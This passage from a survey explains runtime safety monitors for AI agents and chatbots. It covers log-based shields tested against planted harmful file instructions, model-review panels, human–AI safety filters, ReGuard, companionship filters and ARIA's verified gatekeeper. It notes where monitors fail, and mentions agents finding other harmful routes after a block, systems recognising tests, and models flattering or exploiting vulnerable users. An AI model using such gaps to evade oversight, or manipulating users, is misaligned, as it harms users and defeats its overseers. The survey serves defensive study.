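| How the shield treats the logs | Certified risk | Harm with an adversarial controller | State-and-call pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes observed frequencies as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
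| Certifies only the agent that made the logs | 0%, for that agent | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids anything seen fewer than 10 times | none | 0% | 80.2% |
| Uses a Bayesian estimate | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's method | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The top two shields failed because they treated harm that had never occurred in the logs as impossible. The comparison is less informative about lost work, because the competent agent never proposed a forbidden call. It succeeded in 99% of runs behind all five shields, including the one that forbade four pairs in five.

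The tests with language models provide more information about the shield's drawbacks. Three small Qwen2.5 models worked behind the shield built from the scripted agent's logs. In about a quarter of the runs, a file contained a planted instruction to do something harmful. The table shows the results with the models' randomness switched off, in 150 runs each.

| Model size, in parameters | Harm without shield | Harm with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
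|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

Counting other settings and the scripted agent, 1,050 runs behind the shield ended without harm. The models tested are far weaker than the leading models of 2026. The proof also covers stronger models, but their success rates could be quite different.

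The guarantee depends heavily on the engineer's list of possible outcomes, and it is void if the list omits one. Suppose an agent can repeat a call ten times, and each use has up to a 3.2% chance of causing harm. The risk over the task is then up to 28%. To keep it within 5% by the formula above, the company would need about 158,000 harmless logged uses of that call. For routine calls, the engineer must therefore usually be able to rule out harm altogether.

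The chosen facts must also capture everything that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei prove that if the rest of the history can change the probabilities by a distance η, the risk over T calls grows by at most Tη/2. For ten calls, an η of 0.01 could use up the entire 5% budget. Their statistical test on the file system found no sign of such an effect, but random variation could have produced values up to 0.20. The test therefore cannot confirm a tolerance as small as 0.01. It detected the effect when they removed the fact about confirmation.

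The simulation represents people only through that confirmation. Each time the agent reads a file before it has confirmation, the confirmation arrives with probability one half, whichever model is in control. A real employee may approve the change more often when a persuasive model asks than when a clumsy one does. The proof assumes that the plant responds to the same call in the same way whichever model makes it. This assumption fails if an employee reads the model's message, unless the state or the type of call records everything in the message that could influence her decision.

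### When the check is a judgement

Some harmful tool calls follow every written rule. In an example from He and Yu, an agent that has to free disk space finds a backup folder named "active". It takes the name to mean backups that are still being made, and decides to delete the contents. But the folder holds the only copies from which the company could restore its database. The agent has permission to delete files there, and the command is valid.

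An engineer who foresaw this could write a rule requiring that at least one usable backup remain. For cases that nobody foresaw, Semantic Quorum Assurance submits each proposed change to a panel of language models. Each model has a role, such as security auditor or database administrator, and can read information about the system but not change it. The agent proposing the change must supply its evidence as well as the command.

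The size of the panel depends on a consequence score between 0 and 1:

base score = max(B·P, γ·I, λ·D)

R = 1 − (1 − base score)(1 − η·U).

B is the share of the infrastructure affected, P the level of privilege required, I the irreversibility, D the sensitivity of the data, and U the uncertainty of the evidence. The other letters are scaling constants, and η here is unrelated to Baheri and Wei's η. With all constants at 1, a deletion with B = 0.2, P = 0.5, I = 0.9 and D = 0.3 has a base score of 0.9. If U is 0.5, the final score is 0.95. Averaging the three terms of the base score would have given 0.43, making an almost irreversible deletion look fairly routine.

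Low-scoring changes went to two reviewers and high-scoring ones to seven. Each approval counts in proportion to the reviewer's authority in that field and a confidence value based on the reviewer's past accuracy. The total must reach a threshold that rises with R, and a confident rejection from a reviewer in a critical role blocks the change. The panel must also include different models, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

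He and Yu tested the design on invented but realistic changes to cloud systems, which they labelled safe or unsafe themselves.

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing agent reviews itself | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Semantic Quorum Assurance | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The median check took between 1.5 and 4.1 seconds. The guarantee differs in kind from Baheri and Wei's. He and Yu prove that no change can happen without the required votes, but only testing can indicate how often the votes are wrong. When they simulated reviewers who always made the same errors, the panel approved 8.4% of unsafe changes.

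The 0.3% applies to a single proposal, so the panel also has the retry problem that Wan and colleagues describe. If its errors were independent, it would have a 26% chance of passing at least one of 100 different unsafe changes.

False alarms would also be a bigger problem in normal use than in the test, where about a third of the changes were unsafe. If only one change in 1,000 were unsafe, the panel would reject about 31 safe changes for every unsafe one, so an operator who checked the rejections would nearly always find nothing wrong.

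The score includes people only indirectly. B measures the share of servers or other resources affected, not the number of people who depend on them. A change to one small server counts as minor on this measure even if a clinic uses it to book patient appointments.

### Refusing, pausing, undoing and asking

Refusing a tool call leaves the plant as it was, much like stopping a robot arm, but it can do harm when it interrupts a task partway through. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to move her to a later flight. The agent cancels the old booking, and the monitor then correctly applies its budget rule and blocks the new one, leaving her without a flight. A monitor could avoid this by requiring the agent to secure the new seat before cancelling the old booking, but it would have to check the plan as well as the individual calls. Baheri and Wei's proof assumes that HALT is safe from every state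 that isn't already harmful, so the engineer would have to count "old flight cancelled, no new one booked" as a harmful state.

A shield's benefit depends a good deal on what the agent does after a refusal. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 3.3% to 38.7% because the shield let it try again instead of ending the task at the first refusal. When the shield blocked it from changing its permissions before it had confirmation, it went back for the confirmation. But in one airline task, Reddy and colleagues' agent kept running into the same check and failed all five times.

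When a monitor blocks an action, the agent may also look for another harmful way to do the task. Dantas and colleagues cite a study of customer-service agents in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The airline checks had the opposite effect, perhaps because the forbidden call was often the mistake that made the task fail, and because each refusal came with a reason. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very weak because each claim rests on only one or two studies.

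AgentSpec's option of asking the model to reconsider returns the decision to an unverified component, so it is not a fallback in the Simplex sense. Reconsidering can produce a better plan, but the monitor has to check that plan too.

Pausing gives the monitor time to gather information, but the plant may change in the meantime. For example, an agent might get approval to delete an unused account just before the account's owner logs in again. He and Yu therefore tie each approval to a version number for the part of the system it concerns, and cancel the approval if that part has changed. This can block tool calls that the change didn't affect, an error that *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) sets out to measure.

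A monitor can restore a file from a saved copy, but it cannot undo a message that somebody has read. Restoring an earlier version can also destroy other people's work. If an agent damages a shared calendar at nine and the monitor restores the earlier version at noon, every appointment that colleagues added in between is lost.

Asking a person brings in knowledge that the monitor lacks, but it takes that person's time and attention. He and Yu argue that reviewers who see dozens of harmless requests an hour will approve them carelessly, but they did not test this. Their comparison also assumes a typical wait of 12 minutes for a human decision, which they did not measure. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* cites formal monitors that raised an alarm in 29.3% of harmless runs. At that rate, an agent with 100 harmless jobs a day would cause about 29 interruptions.

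The wording of the question matters too. If the agent had asked the woman on Friday whether to send $100 to Bob, she would have said yes. She could have caught the mistake if it had asked whether to send $100 to her son.

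## Filters for conversations between people and AI

A monitor could have distinguished the woman's two payments to Bob only if it had some model of her. A chatbot's monitor needs such a model even more, because a message does nothing until somebody reads it and acts. Cooking advice that is harmless to an adult, for example, may be dangerous to a child.

In 2024 Bajcsy and Fisac published the most explicit account so far of what a safety monitor must know about people. They extend the safety filter from physical machines to AI systems in general. The primary controller is a language model, its command is the next message or tool call, and the plant includes the person the model is talking to.

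### A state that includes somebody's mind

The state of the car in front of the wall was a position and a speed. Bajcsy and Fisac use a joint state with three parts:

- the state of the world, such as which bowl is in the microwave
- the AI's internal state, which is the network's numerical summary of the conversation so far
- the person's internal state, meaning their beliefs and intentions

Each message from the AI affects what the person believes. The person acts on that belief, and the action changes both the world and what the person writes next.

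Nobody can observe the whole joint state. The filter can read the AI's internal state directly, but it has to infer the state of the world and the person's state of mind from it. The AI's internal state therefore corresponds to a range of possible worlds and states of mind, all consistent with the conversation so far.

### Needs and values

The failure set contains every combination of a state of the world and a person's state of mind that violates a critical human need. The paper's examples are people who are physically injured, financially ruined, socially ostracised or psychologically harmed. This is much broader than the failure set of a robot arm, which includes contact with a person but not the person's fear.

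Bajcsy and Fisac treat values as part of the objective, which the AI tries to maximise, and needs as constraints that must hold at all times. Suppose a useful answer scores 1 point but leads to a burn in one conversation out of 10,000, and a burn scores −1,000. The answer is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 points on average, so an AI that maximises points will give it. If avoiding burns is a constraint instead, usefulness cannot offset a burn.

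The distinction is harder to draw for real people. A retired woman who wants to put half her savings into a friend's restaurant may be acting on her values, endangering a need, or both, and the filter cannot run until this is settled.

### The child and the microwave

In the paper's main example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food, and the chatbot is about to tell the child to take a bowl. A filter that judged only the text would pass this reply, but the child might put a metal bowl in the microwave, which could start a fire. The human–AI safety filter changes the reply to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

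Whether the first reply has to change depends on what the child might do before the chatbot's next message. The table shows the answer under three assumptions.

| What the child may do | "Take a bowl" | "Take a microwave-safe bowl" |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for each instruction and follows it | Passes | Passes |
| May start the microwave without waiting, but follows explicit instructions | Fails | Passes |
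| May do anything a child is physically able to do | Fails | Fails |

In the top row, the chatbot can still ask about the bowl before it mentions the microwave, so the danger is avoidable and a filter that intervenes only when necessary would wait. Bajcsy and Fisac's version of the example fits the middle row. In the bottom row, every reply fails, and so does silence, because the child could microwave a metal bowl without any advice.

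The middle row also depends on the child knowing what "microwave-safe" means. If the child doesn't, the reply must explicitly rule out metal. The filter therefore needs an estimate of what the child understands as well as what the child can do.

### The worst case and the theorem

Bajcsy and Fisac call the human actions that the filter must prepare for "allowable". The filter recomputes them at each step from the AI's internal state. Designers can allow everything a person could do, or exclude some behaviour, such as knowingly doing something harmful. With that exclusion, if the conversation suggests that the child knows metal is dangerous in a microwave, the filter stops preparing for the child to use the metal bowl. A child who typed "ok" without understanding would then be unprotected against that mistake.

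The rest is a game like the one used to compute a safe set for a machine. The AI chooses messages, and an imaginary opponent chooses the most harmful allowable action each time. The value of a starting state is

V = max over AI strategies of (min over allowable human behaviour of (the smallest margin ever reached)),

where the margin measures how far the AI's internal state is from the failure set. If V is zero or more, some strategy keeps the conversation safe against everything on the list. The best such strategy serves as the fallback, and the monitor checks whether it would still work after the message that the language model proposes.

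The theorem resembles the one that Hsu and colleagues proved for machines, and holds for any language model. As before, the monitor must accept the fallback at the start, and the filter must replace every message that fails the monitor's test. For conversations, the guarantee also depends on these conditions:

- The monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback could keep the conversation safe after each proposed message.
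- The person takes only allowable actions.
- The AI's model of how its internal state will change is correct.

Any fallback will do, though a poor one makes the filter interrupt more often.

The formula for computing V gives a weaker guarantee than the theorem states, because it takes the worst case over people's actions but an average over what the AI might observe next. Suppose a message leads to a margin of 3 half the time and −1 the other half. The average is 1, so the message passes, even though it is unsafe half the time. A strict guarantee would have to take the worst case over observations too.

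The theorem also guarantees only that the AI will never reach an internal state in which, by its own assessment, somebody may have come to harm. Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a chatbot that produces a racist slight and has no way to detect how it affected the user. If the user says nothing, the theorem can hold even though she is hurt. Cruise's software had a similar failure when it located the pedestrian beside the car instead of under it.

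How well the filter works depends heavily on how the AI's assessment treats uncertainty. If the assessment counts every state where harm is possible as a failure, the filter gains nothing from the user's silence, but it will pass hardly any conversations. If the assessment reacts only to signs of distress, a fallback could satisfy it by changing the subject whenever they might appear.

### Where the needs come from

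Somebody or something has to tell the filter what people need. Bajcsy and Fisac list four sources.

| Source | Whose needs | How the AI learns them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' rules | Everyone's | Designers write them down | A ban on illegal or dangerous advice |
| Common sense | Everyone's | From its general training | People need to avoid electrocution |
| Direct feedback | One person's | The person states them | A severe food allergy |
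| Inference from behaviour | One person's | From how the person acts over time | A topic that brings back a past trauma |

As evidence for the common-sense source, they showed GPT-4 a conversation in which a chatbot explains how to make popcorn to someone whose parents are out. Asked whether the user might have been harmed, GPT-4 listed unsuitable dishes, trapped steam and cooking for too long. The authors call this evidence anecdotal. The example also shows how quickly possible hazards add up. The warnings were all reasonable, but the user most likely made the popcorn safely, and a filter that blocked every possible hazard would have blocked this conversation.

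Direct feedback requires a filter that accepts new constraints while it runs. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a single learned filter for physical tasks that takes a constraint as an ordinary sentence. It performed about as well as filters trained for one constraint each, and it also worked on some constraints that were not in its training data, though less well. But it handles only certain types of constraint, such as avoiding an obstacle, and it doesn't guarantee that any constraint will hold. "I am allergic to peanuts" is a much harder constraint, because the filter would have to recognise every recipe and restaurant order it applies to.

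When a chatbot infers people's needs from their behaviour, they don't have to disclose painful things, but they may never learn what it has inferred. A user who drops a subject out of boredom could find the chatbot avoiding it from then on, with no obvious way to correct the mistake.

### A guardrail that recovers instead of refusing

Most filters for language models classify a text as acceptable or not and refuse if it isn't. Refusing is a poor fallback when the situation is already dangerous. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), by Pandya, Bland and colleagues including Bajcsy and Fisac, introduces ReGuard, a filter that proposes a safe action instead.

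ReGuard is a small language model with a billion parameters, further trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The simulator measures the real margin after each action, for example the distance to the nearest obstacle. Apart from a discount factor that makes training stable, the model learns this score for each action:

score = min(margin after this action, best score available from there).

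If steering straight leaves a car 3 metres from an obstacle, but even the best manoeuvre from there ends 0.2 metres inside it, steering straight scores −0.2 and the filter blocks it. The fallback is the action with the highest score. Because the monitor and the fallback come from the same calculation, the monitor learns to act while this particular fallback can still succeed.

The main test used a simulated car that moved at constant speed and could only turn left, turn right or go straight. The models read a text description of its surroundings. In the runs below, each model steered the whole way.

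| What steered the car | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with exact measurements instead of text | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The GPT models had no training for this task, and newer ones may do better. Comparing ReGuard with the model in the third row is more useful because both started from the same small language model. Training on measured outcomes worked far better than training on opinions about safety.

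Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as a filter around other language models and compared it with a filter that could only stop them, a version of the widely used text classifier Llama Guard trained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. Llama Guard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it predicted a crash, whereas a real car would have kept moving. The models completed no more journeys with Llama Guard than without a filter, and they completed the most with ReGuard.

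Giving the classifier a competent steering policy as its fallback hardly helped, because the classifier flagged the danger too late. The car travelled at 10 metres per second with a turning radius of 12 metres, so it could move only about a metre sideways in the half-second before the next decision. The classifier had learned to detect the edge of the constraint set, but a fallback needs to be triggered at the edge of the safe set.

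ReGuard's monitor fell far short of what the theorem requires. It detected only 56% of the actions that led to situations ReGuard could not recover from. It wrongly rejected only about 1% of the actions that the best available fallback could have recovered from.

A second test involved an online shopping cart that had to stay below $50, with at most five items removed. ReGuard and GPT-4o each managed this for seven of eight carts. The small model that ReGuard started from managed five, only two fewer. The budget was also a simple stand-in for a human need. The paper suggests that a better one would be to keep the user's bank balance above her monthly cost of living.

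In a third test, ReGuard could only give advice, and another language model played the driver. When the driver had no particular personality, ReGuard's advice raised the share of journeys that reached the goal from 44.9% to 64.2%. When the driver listened only to urgent advice, the share rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard's prompt contained the right direction, so ReGuard did not have to work it out.

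These experiments leave out much of the 2024 proposal. ReGuard's training has no imaginary opponent that picks the most harmful human response, its only "person" is a program with fixed behavior, and its failure set is fixed in advance. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a simulator that reliably detects harmful outcomes. A simulator can easily detect a crash or an overspent budget, but it can't easily detect whether a remark has humiliated somebody.

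### Estimating how attached a user has become

Picano and Niyato (2026), working independently of Bajcsy and Fisac, come closer to monitoring the person's internal state in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*. They want to prevent a companion chatbot from gradually replacing a user's human relationships, which can happen even if no single message is objectionable.

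The model has five stages. The user first treats the chatbot as a tool, then attributes feelings to it, adapts her behaviour to it, becomes attached to it in daily life, and finally lets it displace other people. Only the last stage counts as harm. The filter cannot observe which stage she is in, so it estimates the probability of each from cues in her messages, such as statements that she is lonely.

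The chatbot has five ways to reply, ranging from encouraging the companionship to directing the user towards other people. The latter is the fallback. The filter uses three models of how this user might respond. It allows a reply only if at least one plan starting with that reply keeps the risk of harm over the next eight turns within a limit, such as 5%, under all three models. Among the allowed replies, a planner gives priority to those that leave open the most continuations that are both safe and useful.

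Picano and Niyato tested this on 600 simulated conversations of 30 turns each. Always choosing the most useful reply led to harm in 99.8% of them, partly because encouraging companionship has the highest usefulness score in their model. The table compares other methods at the 5% limit, first with an effective fallback and then with one half as effective. Usefulness ranges from 0.25 to 1.

| How the chatbot chooses | Harm, effective fallback | Usefulness | Harm, weak fallback | Usefulness |
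|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, seven turns ahead | 0.17% | 0.62 | 0.17% | 0.62 |
| Filter that remembers the conversation but checks only the next turn | 0.50% | 0.62 | 9.00% | 0.62 |
| Most useful reply that the safety check allows | 6.33% | 0.67 | 7.83% | 0.59 |
| Always the safest plan | 0% | 0.25 | 0% | 0.45 |

Looking ahead made little difference when the fallback worked well, but a large difference when it worked poorly. This is consistent with the idea of a safe set, since a monitor with a less effective fallback must act earlier.

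A planner that looked only two turns ahead misidentified the user's stage on 44% of turns, yet 2.7% of its conversations ended in harm. It could tolerate these errors because it weighed all the possible stages instead of relying on the most likely one. But a simple filter that checked each message separately had the same harm rate and almost the same usefulness, so tracking the user had little benefit in this setting.

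A filter can also track the conversation without modelling the person. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) adds up warning signs across a session, such as topic drift, accumulated disclosures and weakening refusals. When Picano and Niyato simulated a rule of this kind, 5.3% of conversations led to harm, about twice the rate with the two-turn planner, and usefulness was nearly the same.

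All these figures depend on invented users. The filter learned its cues from messages written by language models, and the researchers assigned the usefulness scores. They checked the cues on 177 real messages, but other language models had labelled those messages. They write that the model still needs testing against records of real relationships over time.

The risk limit also covers only the next eight turns and then renews, but a companion chatbot may talk to the same person every day for years. If every eight-turn stretch carried the full 5% risk allowed, the chance of harm over 100 stretches would exceed 99%.

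The fallback could itself do harm. The safety check assumes that one way of replying, in practice directing the user to other people, is the most protective for every user at every stage. A user with nobody to turn to might take that reply as a rejection. The model has no stage for this reaction, so the filter would count the reply as safe.

### From a proof to a statistical estimate

Lui Sha's original argument for Simplex was that the monitor could be simple enough to verify. But in a human–AI safety filter, the monitor, the fallback and the model of the person are all likely to be neural networks. Bajcsy and Fisac accept that this will probably limit the field to statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, and that rare catastrophes could still happen. They propose using statistical methods to calculate how confident designers can be in the learned parts. They also argue that the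 filter will improve as AI models do.

Showing that a filter rarely fails takes many tests. If a filter handles N independent test conversations without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/N, with 95% confidence. Showing that it fails less than once in a million conversations therefore takes about three million tests without a failure. The paper mentions that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023. If each user had one conversation a week, that failure rate would still allow up to 100 failures a week.

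The test conversations must also resemble real ones, and nobody can safely run millions of risky conversations with real people. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using language models to generate a wide range of possible human responses. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) later compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulators cooperated too readily and showed little of the frustration and ambiguity of real users. A filter that relied on them would probably leave out the responses that are most important to consider.

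In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Their participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Bajcsy and Fisac hope that a filter that prepares for unlikely responses as well as likely ones will protect people whose behaviour is rare in the training data, but it will do so only if the model that generates the responses can produce the responses those people would give.

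*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more favourable, concluding that simulated users can be an effective and cheap substitute for real ones when developers evaluate an assistant. But a simulator can rank assistants correctly by modelling typical users accurately, which is not enough for a worst-case filter because its safety depends on how unusual users behave.

### How pessimistic to be about people

A filter that accounts for more possible human actions can let fewer messages through. Bajcsy and Fisac respond that the filter only has to keep the cautious fallback available, so the language model can be as helpful as possible until the last moment when switching to the fallback is still safe.

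This is a good reply to the worry that the AI would always be cautious, and the bottom row of the companionship results shows what it avoids. It doesn't help if the filter's list of human actions is too long, since the last safe moment may then come before the conversation starts, as in the bottom row of the microwave table. The authors hope that models that understand context will be able to shorten the list, and they call the right degree of pessimism an open challenge.

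There is some evidence that better prediction reduces false alarms. *SafeDream* (2026) describes a monitor that simulates where a conversation is heading to catch users trying to talk a model out of its safety rules. On one benchmark, it raised the alarm 1.11 turns before the attempt succeeded, with a false-alarm rate of 7.9%. Without its predictive part, it raised the alarm only 0.30 turns ahead, and the false-alarm rate rose to 9.8%. WildGuard, a filter that doesn't use prediction, had a false-alarm rate of 22.4%. These monitors detect users' attempts to get around the model's rules, though, and harm to the user may be harder to predict.

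Prediction also cannot distinguish between people who write the same thing. If a child and an adult ask an identical question and nothing else distinguishes them, the limit that Wan and colleagues proved applies, and a filter must withhold a dangerous answer from the adult as often as from the child. To treat them differently, the filter needs to learn more about who is asking, which means users lose some privacy.

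### Foreseeing people and steering them

A model that can predict how people will react to a message could also help its owner choose messages that make them do what the owner wants. Bajcsy and Fisac raise this objection themselves, noting that AI systems already learn to flatter users for approval and that future ones could pursue longer plans on behalf of a third party.

Their main reply is that the filter doesn't need the probability of each reaction, because it prepares for every plausible one equally, and that a list without probabilities is less useful to a manipulator. This is a reasonable defence of the monitor, but less so of the fallback. The fallback has to find words after which the person will not do anything harmful, which requires information about which words rule out which actions, and a manipulator needs the same information.

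The advice experiment by Pandya and colleagues illustrates the problem. They prompted the guardrail to convince the driver in fewer than 20 words, without repeating any distances or obstacle positions. For the driver who ignored calm advice, they added that he would do the opposite unless the guardrail convinced him that the matter was urgent. The simplest way to succeed is to call everything urgent, and the filter intervened on 72% of that driver's steps. The simulated driver kept believing it, but real people might learn to ignore it, as the F-16 pilots did with their warnings.

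Knowing which users are vulnerable creates a similar problem. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes how a model trained on users' feedback can learn to exploit only those who reward harmful behaviour and treat everyone else properly. Picano and Niyato's filter includes a number for how susceptible each user is to growing attached, and uses it to apply more caution with susceptible users. A company that profits from attachment could use the same number to decide which users to encourage.

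Training the language model differently would reduce its incentive to manipulate. *RLHS* (2025) has evaluators rate advice only after seeing a simulation of its consequences, instead of on first impressions. In simulations and in experiments with people, models trained this way helped users more than models trained on immediate feedback did, and user satisfaction stayed high. The method is less suited to advice whose effects unfold over many steps, which a simple simulation may not capture.

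Bajcsy and Fisac also reply that a secure filter, which no unauthorised party can remove or alter, would help detect a model that tries to manipulate its users. This protects users from outsiders and from the model itself, but not from the company that runs the chatbot, which is authorised to alter the filter and may profit when users stay longer or spend more. They look to technical standards and regulators to protect users from the company.

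## Guaranteed safe AI: proposals for verified gatekeepers

A learned filter for conversations can offer only a statistical estimate of how often it fails. Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals that aim to provide mathematical guarantees of safety, even for very capable AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who have warned that advanced AI could threaten human survival.

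They argue that AI systems used where failures can kill should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and that testing alone cannot show that they do. Testers spent months on ChatGPT before its release, and users found ways round its precautions within a day. A system might also pass its tests because it recognises them as tests. The authors compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas fewer than 0.4% per decade did so once engineers had a better theory of structures. (Better materials presumably helped too.)

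### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The guarantee has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs would affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, for example by limiting the probability that somebody gets hurt. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or at least puts a numerical bound on the probability that it does.

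In the simple example of the car driving towards the wall, the world model is the equations for speed and braking, the specification is "do not touch the wall", and the verifier is the calculation with h. As in runtime assurance, nobody needs to understand how the AI chooses its outputs. The verifier can check the whole AI before deployment or each output while the AI runs.

Proofs about complicated systems are hard to find but much easier to check. For the car, one line of algebra shows that full braking never reduces h, the room the car has left, once somebody has proposed the formula for h. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want AI systems to search for proofs and a small, trusted program to check them. They write that the checker needs only a few hundred lines of code. The AI doesn't have to be trusted, because the checker rejects wrong proofs. They would also train the AI only on mathematics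 and computer science, so that it learns little about the outside world.

They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives a few of the levels.

| Part and scale | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model, 0 to 5 | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
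| Specification, 0 to 7 | 2: ordinary language that an AI interprets | 4: formal logic, with neural networks recognising some of the concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier, 0 to 10 | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every case if it ran forever | 9: a proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls for a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 6, the verifier's answer gets closer to the truth as the search continues, but nobody knows how far off it is when the search stops. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains unchecked.

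The water tank's written rule would be at about level 3 for specifications, and a conversation filter that relies on a language model's common sense about human needs would be at level 2. One system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. But a high level in one part can't make up for a low level in another. A level 10 proof combined with a level 1 world model only proves what happens in a simulator, which may be wrong.

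### People as a list of possibilities

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable, since such a model would amount to a general-purpose AI. They suggest that the world model should instead contain a set of things each person might do, without probabilities, and that the verifier should check the specification against all of them. The model of a pedestrian who walks at up to 1 unit per second is of this kind, and it carries the same risk of making the AI overcautious.

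"Harm" is difficult to specify as well. If a chatbot must never give harmful advice, the world model has to predict what people will do with the advice. If the chatbot must never give advice it believes to be harmful, the verifier has to extract beliefs from a neural network, which nobody can do reliably. If designers instead use an easier measure that normally correlates with harm, a capable AI may find plans that score as safe but still hurt people, so the specification has to become more accurate as the AI becomes more capable.

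### When the world departs from the model

A proof made before deployment may rest on a model that later turns out to be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching for signs of this while the AI runs and disabling the AI if any appear. Because disabling a controller can itself be dangerous, as with a car in traffic, they also call for a trustworthy backup that brings the machine to a safe state. In their automated car example, the backup has fewer safety rules to satisfy and makes weaker assumptions about its surroundings, so it can still work when the main system's assumptions fail.

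This is close to Simplex, but in addition to checking commands against the model, the monitor has to check the model against sensor data.

Developers could also approve the AI for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or hand over. The paper gives a simple formula that shows why this matters. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proven safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

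(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With one step an hour and ε at 0.1%, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 97.6% for a day and practically zero for a year. Approving the AI one day at a time reduces the risk over the year only if somebody finds and corrects the model's errors between approvals. ε also has to come from evidence about the world, because no proof can supply it.

### ARIA's gatekeeper

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government research funder, committed £59 million to a programme based on this approach. Dalrymple (2024), the programme's first director, set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI*. He called the central component a gatekeeper, an AI meant to work out the consequences of another AI's actions and keep it within agreed limits.

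To build one, developers would first have frontier models, the most capable AI models available, help experts write a world model and a specification, which people would then audit. Other versions of the same models would search for proofs. Developers would also train a powerful model into a network that is easier to verify. Simplex has no equivalent of this last step because it leaves the primary controller unchanged.

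The plan drew on Simplex for protection at run time, calling for a "backup" policy to take over whenever verification of the main policy failed. Dalrymple cited Black-Box Simplex as an example of checking decisions while a system runs, and also cited Jansen and colleagues' probabilistic shields. He saw an advantage in run-time checks when proving every case in advance would take too much computation.

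He wanted to demonstrate the method in at least one narrow field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. The candidates included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, optimising clinical trials and allocating mobile-phone channels. The problem had to be one that scientists already understood and could in principle predict, so that the main difficulty was the number of interacting parts.

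A successful demonstration was also meant to change how countries and companies compete over AI. Dalrymple thought they might agree to use the most powerful AI only inside guaranteed systems if this approach took less than 15 years and earned more than 5% of what unrestricted AI would. ARIA's *Technical Area 2, Phase 2* (2025), a call for proposals, described a secure facility that would contain frontier AI and use it to produce narrower applications with guarantees.

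### Whose power to cut

Suppose a gatekeeper oversees a local electricity grid. (The figures here are invented.) For three hours on a cold evening, the grid can deliver only 20 megawatts to two districts that need 20 megawatts each. Each district has 10,000 homes, and each home uses 2 kilowatts. The AI controller can cut off one district for the whole three hours, or each district in turn for 90 minutes. If it does nothing, the overload will black out both districts for the evening.

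An engineer might specify that demand must never exceed supply and that at most 60 megawatt-hours may go undelivered. Cutting power to either district for three hours would meet this specification, as would cutting power to each in turn for 90 minutes. Suppose 40 people in one district depend on breathing machines at home, with batteries that last two hours. Cutting power to that district for three hours would stop all 40 machines, even though the plan meets the specification.

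The designers could add these people's addresses and the battery lives of their machines to the world model. Alternatively, they could avoid collecting medical data by assuming that any home might contain such a machine and limiting every outage to 90 minutes. Only the plan that alternates between the districts would then pass.

But that plan could overload the grid when power returns to a cold district. All the heaters start at once and people go back to cooking, so each home might draw 3 kilowatts for a while. The available 20 megawatts would then supply only about 6,700 of the 10,000 homes. The verifier would still approve the plan if the world model left out this surge. With the surge included, it would reject the plan, and the controller would have to find another, such as reconnecting homes in small groups.

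| What the designers need to know | Where it belongs | Cautious assumption |
|---|---|---|
| How much electricity people will use | World model | The highest plausible demand |
| What people do when the power returns | World model | They switch everything on at once |
| How long people can manage without power | World model and specification | Every home has a machine with a two-hour battery |
| Who should lose power first | Specification | None |

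Too much caution would leave the controller unable to act. If the designers assumed that a reconnected home might draw 10 kilowatts, the grid could supply only 2,000 homes by that estimate, and the verifier might reject every plan. The fallback would then have to take over. Grids commonly have automatic relays that disconnect whole areas when demand exceeds supply, regardless of who lives there.

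The last row has no cautious assumption, because sparing one district means cutting off the other for longer. ARIA's original plan therefore included social scientists, who would develop ways for affected people to deliberate about acceptable risks and specifications.

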